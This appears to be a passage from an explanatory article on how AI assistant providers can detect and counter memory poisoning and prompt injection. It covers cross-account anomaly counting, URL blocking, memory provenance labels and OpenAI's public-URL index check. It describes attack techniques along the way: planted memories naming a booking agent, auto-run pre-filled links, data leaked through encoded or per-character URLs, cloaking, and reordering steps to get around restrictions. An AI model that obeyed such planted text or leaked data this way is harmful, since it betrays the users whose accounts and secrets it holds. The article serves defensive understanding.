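Suppose the assistants of 20,000 people read the same travel page, and 10,000 of them save the same note naming an unfamiliar company as the user's preferred booking agent. Each of those 10,000 accounts now has one unusual memory entry. The user will probably never see it, and if they do, they may think the assistant misunderstood something.

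A filter that looks at only one account has little more to go on than the account's owner. If ordinary mistakes lead assistants to save a strange note after 1 in 1,000 of the pages they read, a filter that reported every strange note would raise 100,000 false alarms per 100 million pages, mixed in with the 10,000 real cases.

Sorting the notes by URL makes the attack obvious. Ordinary mistakes would produce about 20 strange notes among the travel page's 20,000 readers, but there are 10,000. The provider could detect the attack much sooner. If only 100 assistants had read the page, the chance of independent mistakes producing five or more strange notes would be less than 1 in 10 million.

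Chu describes a document that corrupts an agent's memory with no detectable anomaly, either when the text enters memory or when it takes effect weeks later. Such an attack can show no anomaly in any single account and still leave a clear pattern across the affected accounts.

Clean-up has the same weakness. If 10,000 accounts have the entry and one victim in a hundred finds and deletes it, 9,900 accounts still have it. The same is true of refused confirmation prompts. If 10,000 people saw a dangerous request and 13.6% refused it, there would be 1,360 warnings about the same page, but each refusal would protect only the person who made it unless somebody counted the refusals.

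### Comparing events across accounts

The company running the assistant can do this counting best, because it handles everyone's sessions. Microsoft has published searches that let employers do a limited version. Security teams can use them to check up to 30 days of company email, Teams messages and clicks for links to AI assistants with prompts containing words such as "remember" or "trusted". One search lists the employees who clicked, so the company can contact them all at once instead of waiting for each to notice a problem.

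Microsoft doesn't report how many malicious links the searches find or how many harmless ones they flag. The searches rely on keywords that an attacker can avoid, and they don't cover what the assistants stored or instructions on web pages. A provider could cover both by comparing the memories that assistants save after reading the same page.

Such a comparison would also produce false alarms. The calculation above assumes that mistakes in different accounts are independent, but people who read the same page often have the same good reason to save something. Thousands of visitors to a conference's website might have their assistants note its date. A cluster of similar memories is therefore a reason to examine the page, but not proof of an attack.

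Cloaking makes that examination harder, since the provider may get a clean version when it revisits the page. The provider can avoid this problem by keeping a copy of the text the assistants originally received. Attackers can also vary the URL, for example by adding a random value to each copy of the link, so the provider has to group pages by site or content instead of exact address. An attacker who spreads the text over hundreds of unrelated sites would be harder to find but would have to do much more work.

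Privacy is a more serious limit. To compare memories, the provider has to process notes about people's health, money and families for a purpose they may not expect. It could instead count how often assistants save something after reading a page, without looking at what they save, but then it couldn't distinguish the conference from the attack. Some business customers may not allow any comparison with other companies' accounts.

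### Blocking a URL for everyone

Once a provider has identified a malicious page or pre-filled link, it can stop all its assistants from opening the page or running the link's prompt. Users don't have to install anything or know about the attack.

A block has to come quickly to prevent most cases. If the travel page poisons 1,000 accounts an hour, a block after two hours prevents 8,000 of the 10,000 cases, and a block the next day prevents none.

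An attacker can easily evade a block on one exact address by copying the page to a new one. Blocking the whole site is more thorough, but when the malicious text is one comment in a Reddit thread, it also cuts assistants off from the rest of Reddit. Attackers could even post such comments on a competitor's site to try to get it blocked. A provider can reduce this harm by removing only the comment before the model reads the page, although that takes more work than blocking an address.

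### Removing planted memories in bulk

A block does not remove memories the page has already planted. To remove those, the provider has to know where each memory came from. If every entry had a record of the pages the assistant read before saving it, the provider could find all 10,000 entries from the travel page, hide them and tell the users.

The record of a memory's source has to survive rewriting. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) points out that an agent may restate a page in its own words, and the resulting note then looks like one of the agent's own harmless memories. The paper proposes having a trusted program record the true origin in a form that no rewriting can change. Copies also need to keep the original source, because Yang and colleagues found that an agent that acts on a poisoned memory can save the instruction again in a new entry.

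The safest rule would be to label every memory saved in a session where the assistant read the page. But if each of the 20,000 sessions in the example produced three memories, deleting everything with that label would remove 50,000 good entries along with the 10,000 bad ones. Hiding the entries and letting users restore them would do less harm than deleting them. The labels would also amount to a partial browsing history, and they can't help with memories saved before the provider began labeling.

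For now, these source labels look more promising for cleaning up after a known attack than for preventing an unknown one. A provider could try to prevent attacks by using the labels to make the assistant less likely to recall anything from an untrusted source. *Utility Under Attack* tested one way of doing this, which combined a memory's relevance with a score for its source, and found no usable setting. It suggests reserving space by source when the assistant retrieves memories, instead of lowering their scores, but nobody had built that version.

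### Making the user start the prompt

Most of the attacks that used pre-filled links depended on the prompt running automatically. A provider can prevent this for all users by making the site wait until the user presses Enter. This adds only one key press, though it would somewhat inconvenience people who use such links as shortcuts.

This rule helps only if the user can see the whole prompt, which Claude's website and desktop app both failed to ensure, and then reads it. Given how people treat other confirmation prompts, many would probably press Enter without reading it, especially after clicking a button to get a summary. The rule also doesn't protect against instructions on a page that the user deliberately asks the assistant to read.

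Provider-side fixes can also fail or come late. Tenable found that ChatGPT still ran pre-filled prompts after OpenAI's first fix, and Microsoft's patches for CoSnitch arrived eight months after Varonis reported it. Until a working fix arrives, users have only their own precautions, and if the flaw is unpublished, they don't know they need them.

### Checking addresses against a public index

Many of these attacks leak data by getting the assistant to open a web address that contains it. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains how ChatGPT guards against this.

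A simpler rule that lets the assistant open only well-known sites can still allow requests to reach the attacker's server, because many of those sites redirect visitors elsewhere. OpenAI also worried that a strict list would produce frequent false alarms and teach people to click through the warnings.

OpenAI therefore checks the exact address. It uses an index of public web addresses built by a crawler, a program that finds pages as a search engine does, with no access to anyone's conversations. When ChatGPT is about to open an address automatically, the system looks for it in the index:

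1. If the address is there, ChatGPT opens it. Someone published the address independently of the conversation, so it is unlikely to contain the user's data.
2. If the address is missing, ChatGPT either tries a different site or shows the user a warning first.

When an assistant adds a stolen password to an attacker's address, it creates an address the crawler has never seen. Encoding the password got past Perplexity's check in CometJacking, but it doesn't help the attacker here, because the address with the encoded password isn't in the index either.

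In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Johann Rehberger, who demonstrated the ChatGPT memory attack, calls the check a significant improvement but thinks small leaks are still possible. An attacker can spell out data with one indexed page per letter or digit, much as Tenable did with Bing links. A six-digit login code takes six requests and a 2,000-character email takes 2,000, so short secrets are at much greater risk than whole mailboxes. Rehberger suggests stopping the agent from visiting the same address twice in a session, which would make repeated characters harder to send.

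He also believes that ChatGPT accepts any address that appears in the user's own message. If this includes messages from pre-filled links, an attacker could get a few addresses accepted by writing them into the link. Those addresses would be the same for every victim, so they couldn't contain data that the assistant found later, but one could lead to further instructions. Some of OpenAI's developers might also not know about the check and leave it out of a new product, as happened with an earlier protection in the Mac app.

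OpenAI says the check doesn't make a page's content trustworthy. A malicious page that thousands of people have shared is almost certainly public, so its address may well be in the index. ChatGPT could then open the page without a warning and read the attacker's instructions. The check also doesn't protect against false memories or data sent out by email.

### Keeping fetched text away from sensitive actions

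An AI model will sometimes believe an attacker, and the most ambitious defences try to limit the resulting damage. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* compares an agent to a customer service worker who can give refunds. Some customers will lie, so the employer uses other systems to cap how much the worker can refund.

OpenAI describes an attack as a combination of a *source*, such as a web page, that lets the attacker influence the assistant, and a *sink*, an action that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending a message to a stranger. ChatGPT's Safe Url safeguard, which includes the index check, looks for information from the conversation that is about to go to a third party, and either blocks the transfer or asks the user to confirm it. OpenAI says most of the attacks it knows of fail earlier because the model refuses, but it gives no figures.

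A stricter design would stop an assistant from taking any sensitive action after reading outside text, whatever the model concluded. Attackers can get around such a rule by changing the order of events. When OpenAI prevented ChatGPT from using its memory after using a connector, Radware had it read the memory first. The attack may also continue in a later session, so the restriction has to apply again whenever the assistant reads outside text saved in its memory.

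*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a system that records each memory's source where the model can't overwrite it. A separate check consults that record before any high-risk action. The experiments also test each part alone. Both are needed, because the record has no effect unless something enforces it, and the check can't judge a memory whose source is lost.

These designs also block things that users want. Someone who tells an assistant to pay the invoice in an email is asking it to act on outside text, since the amount and the account number are in the email. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* criticises an earlier system, MemLineage, because it never let legitimate information from an untrusted source lead to an action. The usual way around this is to ask the user, which brings back the confirmation prompt, though it would appear less often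 and could describe the payment in plain language.

Pre-filled links need special treatment because their text arrives as the user's own message. The provider's website can detect that the prompt came from a URL, label the text as coming from outside, and apply the same restrictions as to other outside text.

Even a perfect separation would control only what the assistant does. It could stop the assistant from paying a criminal, but the assistant's summary of a page could still repeat a false claim that a supplier has changed its bank account. The user might then pay the criminal themselves.
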